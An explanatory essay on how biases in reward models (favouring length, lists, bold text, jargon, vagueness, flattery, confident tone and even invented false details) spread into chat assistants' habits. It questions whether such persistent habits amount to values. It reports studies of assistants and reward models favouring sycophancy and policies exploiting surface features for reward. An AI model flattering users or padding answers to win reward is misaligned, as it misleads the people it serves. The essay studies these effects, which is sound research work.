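# Reward-model artifacts as pervasive habits in language models, and why they resemble values

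## What post-training does, and what a persistence test claims

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, and the chat assistants that companies build on such models have habits that users soon recognise. Suppose three people consult the same assistant. One asks whether she can deduct a home office from her income tax, another asks whether the last couplet of a sonnet works, and the third wants help with a sorting function that crashes on an empty list. Each gets several paragraphs where two sentences would have been enough. The assistant praises the question, the poem and the code, and it surrounds the useful part of each answer with phrases like "generally" and "it may depend" and a suggestion to check with somebody qualified.

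The assistant may behave the same way about tax, verse and code because it cares about being thorough, careful and kind. Or the training process may have rewarded long, cautious and flattering text slightly more, and the assistant picked up the pattern without aiming at thoroughness or kindness at all. Both explanations predict much the same transcript in all three conversations.

The choice between them has practical consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, point out that a model with preferences among tasks might work less hard on those it disfavours, that its preferences might conflict with its users', and that some philosophers would base claims about AI welfare on them. All three points depend on being able to tell a preference from a quirk of training.

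### How a model learns to answer

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers run the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment that comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, from a recipe to a forum argument, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question instead of adding more questions. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, stress that the text comes from sources with very different values, so the model learns from a mixture of outlooks.

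*Post-training* is all training after that point. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model practices the same prediction task on a much smaller set of example conversations. A person or another model wrote the assistant's part in these conversations. After this stage, the model responds to questions by answering them.

Then comes *preference tuning*. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, so developers show annotators a prompt with two answers and record which one they pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these verdicts to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

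$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are the two answers, *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust *r* to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all the pairs.

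This formula doesn't account for why an answer won. If annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60 times in 100, the best-fitting scores put the longer answer about 0.4 points ahead. The annotators may have mistaken length for effort, or they may have skimmed. Their verdicts look the same either way, and don't show that nobody intended to reward length.

In the last step of RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual name for the language model in this role is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, and the balance between score and penalty has an exact formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It works straight from the pairs, raising the probability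 of each winning answer relative to the losing one, compared with where the model started. Its derivation assumes the same Bradley-Terry link, so a lean in the verdicts reaches the policy by this route too. (Developers also train models on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as code with tests. Human taste has less of a hand in that.)

A reward model grades the policy from outside, and its scores don't measure the policy's own goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against conflating the two, though they also argue that language models have values of their own.

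### Artifact, habit and held preference

Two terms help distinguish the two readings of the tax, sonnet and code conversations. A *surface feature* is a property of an answer that can vary while the substance stays the same, such as its length or the use of a favourite word. A *reward artifact* is a tendency of the reward signal to favour a surface feature that nobody meant to reward. The artifact is a property of the signal, and the model may or may not learn to produce the feature it favours.

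If the model picks anything up, it may be a *habit*, meaning a disposition to behave in a certain way regardless of what the behaviour achieves. For example, a person might still pad every email years after leaving an office where people liked long ones. A *held preference* is a disposition to bring something about. It guides choices between means, holds even when acting on it requires sacrifices, and responds to relevant facts. A *value* is a held preference that is lasting and general.

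If the assistant in the home-office example has a preference that the woman understand her tax position, it should give a shorter answer once she mentions that she is an accountant and only needs the current threshold. It should use a small table where that would explain the matter better than six paragraphs. If long answers were penalized, it should accept the penalty when she needed a long answer to understand, and otherwise keep the answer short. An assistant with only a habit of writing at length would write six paragraphs in all of these cases.

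Researchers disagree about where this line falls and how sharp it is. Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, partly to avoid questions about consciousness. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks, made each model start on the one it chose, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Developers use the same formula for reward models, but here it is fitted to the language model's own choices. By this definition, a model that reliably picks the shorter of two alphabetising tasks has a preference, whatever purpose the choice serves, if any.

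In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use "values" to mean preferences that reflect non-arbitrary general principles, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world or wanting to support the company that built the model. They do not assume that a model pursues its values in every context, and they acknowledge that inferring values from behaviour risks mistaken attribution. A stable tic, such as a fondness for one particular adverb, can therefore meet the definition in *AI Revealed Preferences* but not this one, while the opposite can be true of a principled loyalty that appears only in some contexts.

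Researchers also disagree about how much a preference must affect behavior to count as one. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models compare 72 entities in pairs and rank half of them directly. The two orderings agreed closely in every model, with rank correlations of .91 to .92. The models' advice on where a user should donate followed the pairwise preferences even more closely (.94 to .98). But on a reading-comprehension test where correct answers would earn money for one of the entities, only two of the five models did better for entities they preferred, and only slightly. On complex agentic tasks, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

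*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between preference and behaviour in a range of recent models, though it leaves open that preference-seeking might appear in untested environments. A small piece of contrary evidence comes from an exploratory experiment in which Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A ranking that affects a model's advice but mostly not its effort meets part of the definition of a held preference given above. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it counts as one, and the working definitions here specify what the words mean without settling that dispute.

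### The persistence test

Most attempts to find values in language models borrow, openly or not, from the psychology of human values. The central figure in that field is Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose theory researchers have studied in more than 65 countries. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz (2003) lists six features of values. They are beliefs tied to feeling, they refer to desirable goals, they apply across actions and situations, they serve as standards for judging people and events, they are ordered by importance, and their relative importance guides action when several apply at once.

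For language models, the most important feature of values is that they transcend situations. Honesty, one of Schwartz's examples, can matter in an office, a classroom, a football match or an election, and among strangers as much as among relatives. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) uses this feature to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. According to *Psychology and Value*, a chapter on the history of the subject, most psychologists also see values as abstract motivational goals that transcend situations.

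Survey researchers had already used this feature to infer an underlying value, such as materialism, from what people's answers to questions in separate domains had in common. Schwartz is wary of this method because several values may lie behind any one opinion, and answers to questions about particular circumstances change with the circumstances. In a study he cites, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a four-item questionnaire substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. He says an investigator who insists on working from opinions must ask a great many questions across many domains and look for consistencies that may not be there.

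Schwartz's claim runs from values to persistence: if somebody holds a value, expect to see it in many places. The *persistence test* runs the other way, from what an observer sees in many places to a value. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Values show up across situations. Change the domain, the wording or the task, and a value still guides what the agent does.
2. Arbitrary habits stay local. They appear in settings like the one where the agent picked them up, and fade elsewhere.
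3. This disposition has survived a change of domain, wording or task.
4. Therefore this disposition is a value and not an arbitrary habit.

Schwartz supplies only the claim that values show up across situations. That claim can rule out some candidates, such as a concern for honesty that vanished whenever the topic changed, but it can't establish that a persistent disposition is a value. That conclusion also requires the claim that habits stay local and an unstated assumption that the disposition must be either a habit or a value. That assumption is shaky even for humans. A person may be talkative at work and at dinner without valuing talk, and psychologists class such talkativeness as a personality trait. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent but generally not large links between traits and values, and concluded that the two are distinct.

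Nobody needs to believe that habits *never* travel. A more forgiving version of the test treats persistence as evidence, in the ordinary Bayesian way:

$$\frac{P(\text{value} \mid \text{persists})}{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{persists})} = \frac{P(\text{persists} \mid \text{value})}{P(\text{persists} \mid \text{habit})} \times \frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{habit})}$$

If 90% of values but only 10% of habits persist when the topic changes, then seeing a disposition persist multiplies the odds that it is a value rather than a habit by nine. If 90% of habits also persist, the same observation leaves the odds unchanged.

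Many studies of language models reason this way, though few spell the argument out. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) gave 21 models a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory after simulated conversations on various topics. By its standard, a model's expressed values should change with its assigned persona but not with topics unrelated to values. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, randomised the persona instead and found that the answers stayed skewed in the same direction, especially on harm avoidance and fairness. They took this as a sign of strong internal biases and value preferences.

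*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) instead gave models a Schwartz questionnaire within a single session to test whether their answers about compatible values rose and fell together, as people's do.

Mazeika and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion, that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, varied the order of the options, and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of utility. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). This kind of coherence is a stricter test than persistence alone, though stability across framings is part of the case. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes this literature as motivating researchers to treat model outputs as evidence of underlying priorities, and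 lists stability across prompts among the literature's main concerns.

Other researchers dispute this stability. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that commercial models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios and found that minor prompt changes could often flip those choices. Trhlik and colleagues object that earlier checks varied only incidental details such as phrasing and the order of options. They embedded the same questions in different tasks, including writing a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post, and collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. The models' broad rankings of outcome categories held up, but their exchange rates changed. For trade-offs such as how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another, the median shift was a factor of 2.47. The researchers conclude that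 such measurements describe a model in a particular context, not the model in general.

These critics dispute the results but accept the test itself. They treat a failure to persist as a reason to doubt that a model has fixed values, which assumes only that values show up across situations. Both sides give much less scrutiny to the claim that habits stay local, which is the claim that reward artifacts give reason to doubt. It has some plausibility for people, who pick up habits in particular places and from particular company. But a reward model uses the same parameters to score answers about tax, poetry and code, so if it scores long answers too highly, there is no obvious reason for the error to be limited to one subject.

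The lack of an obvious source in training also does little to rule out that a disposition is a reward artifact. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. A reward artifact would fit that description too, since nobody wrote it down as an objective.

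## How a bias in the reward reaches every answer

A reward artifact usually starts with the people or models that compare answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted how often certain formats appeared in the winning and losing answers of four preference datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, tended to vote for longer answers and for those with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4, which many developers have used as a cheap substitute for human annotators, favoured the same features, usually more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

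Counts like these can't show that judges preferred an answer for its format, because an answer with a list may also contain more information. So the researchers took formatted answers and removed only the format. A judge indifferent to format would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs, the one with emojis in 86.75% and the one with a list in 75.75%.

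### From verdicts to scores

Any feature that helps the reward model predict such verdicts lowers its training loss, and bold text is much easier to detect than a subtle factual error. Zhang and colleagues tested how many examples it takes to create such a bias. They built a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, removed the samples that contained the format being tested, and added back a few pairs in which the formatted version won. Without the additions, the reward model favoured bold text in 57.5% of test pairs. With roughly 500 added pairs, or 0.7% of the data, the figure was 88%. For lists, the same share raised it from 51% to 77.5%.

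The 500 pairs were enough partly because the researchers had removed every other example of the format, so nothing in the data contradicted them, whereas an ordinary dataset contains plenty of ugly bold answers that lost. The experiment still shows that the added pairs caused the bias, because nothing else changed. The preferences of an existing reward model that the researchers tested also matched the winners and losers in its training set. It preferred bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time.

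### What reward models favour and people don't

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of reward models with people. The study covered five features and used a language model to write *counterfactual pairs*, two answers to the same question that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

Rewriting an answer can also change it in unintended ways, such as smoothing its grammar, and a reward model might respond to those changes. To control for this, the researchers had the language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both versions had the side effects of rewriting.

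They did this for 100 questions per feature and scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a collection of human and synthetic preferences. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

| Feature | What the rewrite exaggerates | How the reward models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Wordy detail that adds little | Chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time; people did so 33.7% of the time |
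| Structure | Lists in place of prose | Chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people |
| Jargon | Technical terms that the question doesn't need | Chose the jargon 47.5% of the time; people did so 20.9% of the time |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user and praise for the question | Chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | Chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and contradicted the human majority on more than half the pairs |

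Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The jargon row shows that a reward model can be biased without favoring the feature in question. The reward models were close to indifferent between plain and technical answers, but people disliked the jargon. By contrast, when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial chat models to pick the better answer, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time.

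Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments. On length, the reported agreement rate implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one in six of the pairs that produced a majority. Agreement was highest on vagueness, but the researchers annotated those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. All the questions were in English and single-turn.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 training examples. When only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the verdict was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in the data.

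Even a well-fitted reward model is likely to amplify a bias in people's choices. Suppose people prefer answers with lists in 65.5% of otherwise equal comparisons. The best-fitting scores put the list about 0.64 points ahead in every such pair, so the list scores higher 100% of the time.

An excess of long winning answers in the training data doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favor long answers. In the training sample, length was related to people's choices in much the same way as in the counterfactual pairs, where people mostly picked the shorter answer.

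Changing the training data can reduce some of these leanings, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on between 500 and 1,000 made-up comparisons per feature, in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always marked as worse. Conflict with the human majority fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models hadn't favored more than people did before the extra training. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed. So a reward model can lose much of a leaning without becoming worse at judging answers overall, which suggests that the leaning did little to help it judge them.

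### Biases that nobody thought to look for

Researchers already suspected all five features. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that doesn't need a list of suspected features. A language model takes a batch of answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models then edit answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps a feature if the reward model scores the edited answers higher while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates them lower. It then proposes variations on the features it kept and repeats the process.

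The researchers ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time topped a leading benchmark for reward models. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them, ten of which held up statistically on fresh prompts. One line of search began with a typo in a sampled answer. It tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and then doubled words, which lowered it further. Extra spacing between words raised the score. This line of search ended with answers that had three spaces between every pair of words. At that stage, they scored 0.41 points higher on average, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

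Another candidate bias was more worrying. When users asked about events that never happened, adding an invented quotation from a named official seemed to raise the score. The researchers then added plausible but false details of any kind, and the average score rose by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the false version a 93% chance of beating the honest one, but the judge preferred the false version only 15.6% of the time.

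Annotators are unlikely to have wanted triple spaces, so that bias probably came from an accident of how the reward model generalises. The method counts a preference as a bias only if the judge disfavours it, so it will miss any bias the judge shares with the reward model. Flattery may be one such bias, since the commercial models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* showed a marked preference for it.

### Leanings that come from the base model

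Developers build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to produce scores, so some of its biases predate any annotator's judgment. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated what reward models keep from the original language model.

They ask a question that can be answered in one word and have the reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as a reply. In earlier work with this method, members of the group asked for the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

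The new study extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The differences were medium-sized. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, both after pretraining alone and after later tuning.

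They also trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, Llama and Gemma needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to come close together, and with Alibaba's Qwen models the gap remained even at that size. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training included a step meant to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leaning too.

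Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words and did not train a chat assistant on them, so the effect on finished assistants is an extrapolation. But the result makes it harder to trace a habit to its source, because a developer could inspect every judgement in the preference data and find no bias towards freedom or love.

### Why one bonus raises a feature everywhere

The last step is the training of the policy, and here a short derivation shows why a habit should spread. Call the reward *r*, the policy *π*, and its starting point, the reference policy, *π*<sub>ref</sub>. For each prompt *x*, training looks for the policy that maximises

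$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

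At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. A little more probability on answer *y* changes the total at the rate *r*(*x*,*y*) − β(log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)] + 1), so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

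where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as the reward "exponentially tilting" the policy that training started from. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out two consequences. If the reward model scores all answers about tax two points higher than all answers about poetry, nothing changes, because anything that depends on the prompt alone disappears into *Z*(*x*). And doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so only the ratio between them matters.

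Now split the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w \cdot f(y)$$

Here *q* is the quality of the answer as a reply to the prompt. The function *f* equals 1 if the answer has the surface feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the size of the accidental bonus. The important thing is that *f* doesn't depend on *x*: bold text is bold text whether the question concerns tax or verse. The best policy is then

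$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{w \, f(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

To get the odds of the feature, add up the probability of all answers that have it and divide by the probability of all answers that don't. Every term in the upper sum contains the same factor *e*<sup>*w*/β</sup>, and no term in the lower sum does. So

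$$\text{odds of the feature, with the bonus} = e^{w/\beta} \times \text{odds of the feature, without the bonus}$$

This holds for every prompt, with the same multiplier. The prompt's subject affects only the odds on the right. If answers with and without the feature are equally good, those odds equal the odds in the reference policy.

This example assumes that *w*/β = 2, which multiplies the odds by *e*² ≈ 7.4, and that quality is equal throughout. The starting rates below are invented.

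| Kind of prompt | Rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 20% | 0.25 | 1.85 | 65% |
| Help with code | 5% | 0.053 | 0.39 | 28% |
| Poems | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.7% |

The reward bias pushed equally hard toward the feature in tax answers, code and poems. The habit is strong in tax answers, moderate in code and almost absent from poems because the feature was more common in some of these than in others to begin with. Somebody who compared only these rates might mistakenly look for a cause specific to tax.

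The multiplier can be large even when the verdicts favor a feature only mildly. If they favor it 60 times in 100, the bonus is only about 0.4 points, as with the longer answers earlier. With β = 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues used to train policies with DPO, *w*/β is 4 and the odds rise about 55-fold. A feature that appeared in 20% of answers would then appear in 93%.

Zhang and colleagues' results match this picture in direction, though they didn't test the constant multiplier. Starting from a Llama model that already tended to use bold text and lists, they trained four policies with differently biased reward models. All four ended up using more of both formats, including the one whose reward model was trained on data with the formatted samples removed. In a second experiment, they compared ordinary DPO with a version that generates fresh answers in several rounds and uses the reward model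 to score each batch. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the fresh-answer version was about as biased as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and further rounds made it much more biased. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias than ordinary DPO.

The researchers argue that formatting is easier to change than quality, and that a policy that keeps writing new answers for the reward model keeps finding ways to exploit this. Based on the formula, resetting the reference policy may also contribute. In the fresh-answer version, they reset it after each round, so each round tilts a policy that the previous round had already tilted. Two full rounds at *w*/β = 2 would multiply the odds by 55, compared with 7.4 for one round.

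### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the bonus is the same for every prompt, which is only partly true of real biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured seven formats on two sets of prompts. On a broad mixture, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, perhaps because a list of steps is often the right answer. The triple-space bias appeared in most, but not all, of the conversational topics they tried. To allow for this variation, we replace *w* with *w*(*x*), which makes the multiplier *e*<sup>*w*(*x*)/β</sup>. Any part of the bonus that all prompts share still affects every answer, while a part specific to how-to guides affects only those guides.

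The leanings that Christian and colleagues found depend even more on the prompt. When they asked for the *worst* thing ever, the pattern reversed, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about achievement higher. A fixed bonus for the word "love" would have raised it in both lists. This leaning is a poor example of a surface feature because it responds to what the question means.

A bias in the reward also has little effect on features that the policy almost never produces, because the formula multiplies their odds, and odds close to zero stay close to zero when multiplied by 7.4. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found no triple spaces in the answers they checked before editing, and they warn that a policy may never learn a bias so far from its usual writing. They still think such biases are worth finding, because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge during training.

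Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and with common settings it couldn't come close. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02 in an experiment of 600 training steps. At that value, a bonus of 0.4 points would multiply the odds of the feature by nearly 500 million at the optimum, so virtually every answer to every prompt would have it. (A reward contains several such bonuses at once, and in that experiment a penalty on length shortened the answers but left the policy overconfident.) When training stops early, the policy has moved only part of the way, and probably farther on some subjects than others, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy produces and gets more chances where a feature is already common. The policy may not even be moving toward the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with pass-or-fail rewards and a small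 β, training tends to collapse onto a few successful answers instead.

The remaining simplification probably makes the formula understate the spread. The formula finds the best policy for each prompt separately, and the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) relies on this separation, which lets the policy change its answers about tax without changing its answers about poetry. But a neural network uses the same weights for both, so an adjustment that makes bold text more likely in tax answers may also make it more likely in poems, even if the reward model doesn't favor it there. The adjustment could also affect subjects that preference tuning left out. Prompts on those subjects have no term in the objective, so if bold text becomes more common in the answers, the change must have come through the shared weights.

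## Length, hedging and stated confidence

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, and they mostly attributed this to a quirk of the learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic comparisons of replies in conversations.

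Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.) To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If training had only made answers longer, the average within each bin would have stayed the same, and the overall average would have risen only because more answers landed in the high-scoring bins.

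On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The average reward rose by 0.82 points, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had less room to grow. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share on WebGPT was 15%.

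Next they threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone, using the score

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer hits the target length *L*, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time. With the real reward model, the figure was 58%. On the other two datasets, the policy trained only on length did one point better than the ordinary one.

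Any preference the simulated annotators may have for long answers can't explain the whole result. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy rewarded for length won more often, with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. If they are right, rewarding a surface feature can accidentally improve the substance of an answer.

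The WebGPT reward model relied mostly on length. When researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They also tried several changes to the reinforcement learning step, including a direct penalty on length. Some of these runs failed to train, and in all the others the answers still ended up longer than at the start.

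### When reward models overcorrect for length

Developers have since put a lot of work into this problem, but Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, still call length bias one of the most persistent biases in RLHF. They define it as a tendency to score longer answers higher even when those answers are no more informative. To detect it, they rewrite an answer at several lengths while keeping its meaning, and check whether the reward model's preference between two answers changes. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the original preference, they attribute that preference to length and retrain the reward model on corrected pairs. They report that this reduces the bias and leads to more concise policies.

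Corrections can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and four newer ones that score near the top of a leading benchmark. They used school mathematics problems, where padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer, padded or not, over the wrong one equally often.

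| Reward model | Picked the concise correct answer over the wrong one | Picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long. It reached 83.7% because the right answer was also the longest, and a test that used only padded answers would have made it look the best of the five. The newer models made the opposite mistake. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this sometimes went too far. A reward model can reasonably mark a right answer down for padding, but not below a wrong one.

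The newer models do not penalize length consistently. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, their scores rose with answer length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those answers were not matched for content, so the longer ones may have deserved their higher scores. But the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also tended to score the wordier answer higher in pairs with roughly the same content.

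Recent reward models may favour wordiness on general questions and penalise it in mathematics. The bonus *w*(*x*) in the previous section's formula would then be positive for some prompts and negative for others. A policy trained on such scores could give long answers about sonnets and short ones about fractions, even though neither pattern reflects a view about what the reader needs.

### Two things called hedging

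People use "hedging" to mean both stating uncertainty about a definite claim and being vague. Suppose the woman with the home office gets the reply "I'm not certain, but I think you can deduct it if you use the room only for work." She can check that claim, and she knows roughly how far to trust it. A vague reply, such as "Whether you can deduct it depends on a range of factors", gives her almost nothing to check, even though it expresses no doubt.

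Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat stated uncertainty. They took questions from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in two ways, beginning either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A sensible reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last.

A hedged wrong answer should rank above a direct wrong one, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the reward model preferred the direct one more often than not. On school mathematics, Skywork's Llama-based model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. The exception was the AllenAI model, which chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

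Hedging also made correct answers lose to wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones. On school mathematics, Skywork's Llama-based model scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

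On mathematics problems, the reward models penalized hedging almost equally whether or not they could answer the question. The penalty would make sense if it applied mainly to questions they could answer. The four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one more than 99% of the time, even on problems where they had ranked the plain wrong answer above the plain correct one. On PlausibleQA, they penalized hedging less on questions they got wrong.

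These tests used one fixed phrase in front of a very short answer. A longer reply that says which of its claims are doubtful, and why, might score better. But the bias against stated uncertainty may well come from the people who compare answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty, and Hosking and colleagues found that annotators miss more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive.

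Bharadwaj and colleagues found a reward for vagueness, which pushes in the opposite direction. Their study and that of Fein and colleagues used different reward models and questions, so combining the results is partly guesswork. But if both results hold for the same reward model, training on its scores would push a policy towards answers that sound confident but are vague.

### Where habitual caveats might come from

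This makes the caveats in the tax, sonnet and code conversations harder to explain. A reward for vagueness could account for "it may depend" but not for "I'm not sure", which reward models usually score lower. The suggestion to check with somebody qualified makes the claim neither vaguer nor less confident, and the experiments above didn't test that kind of caveat.

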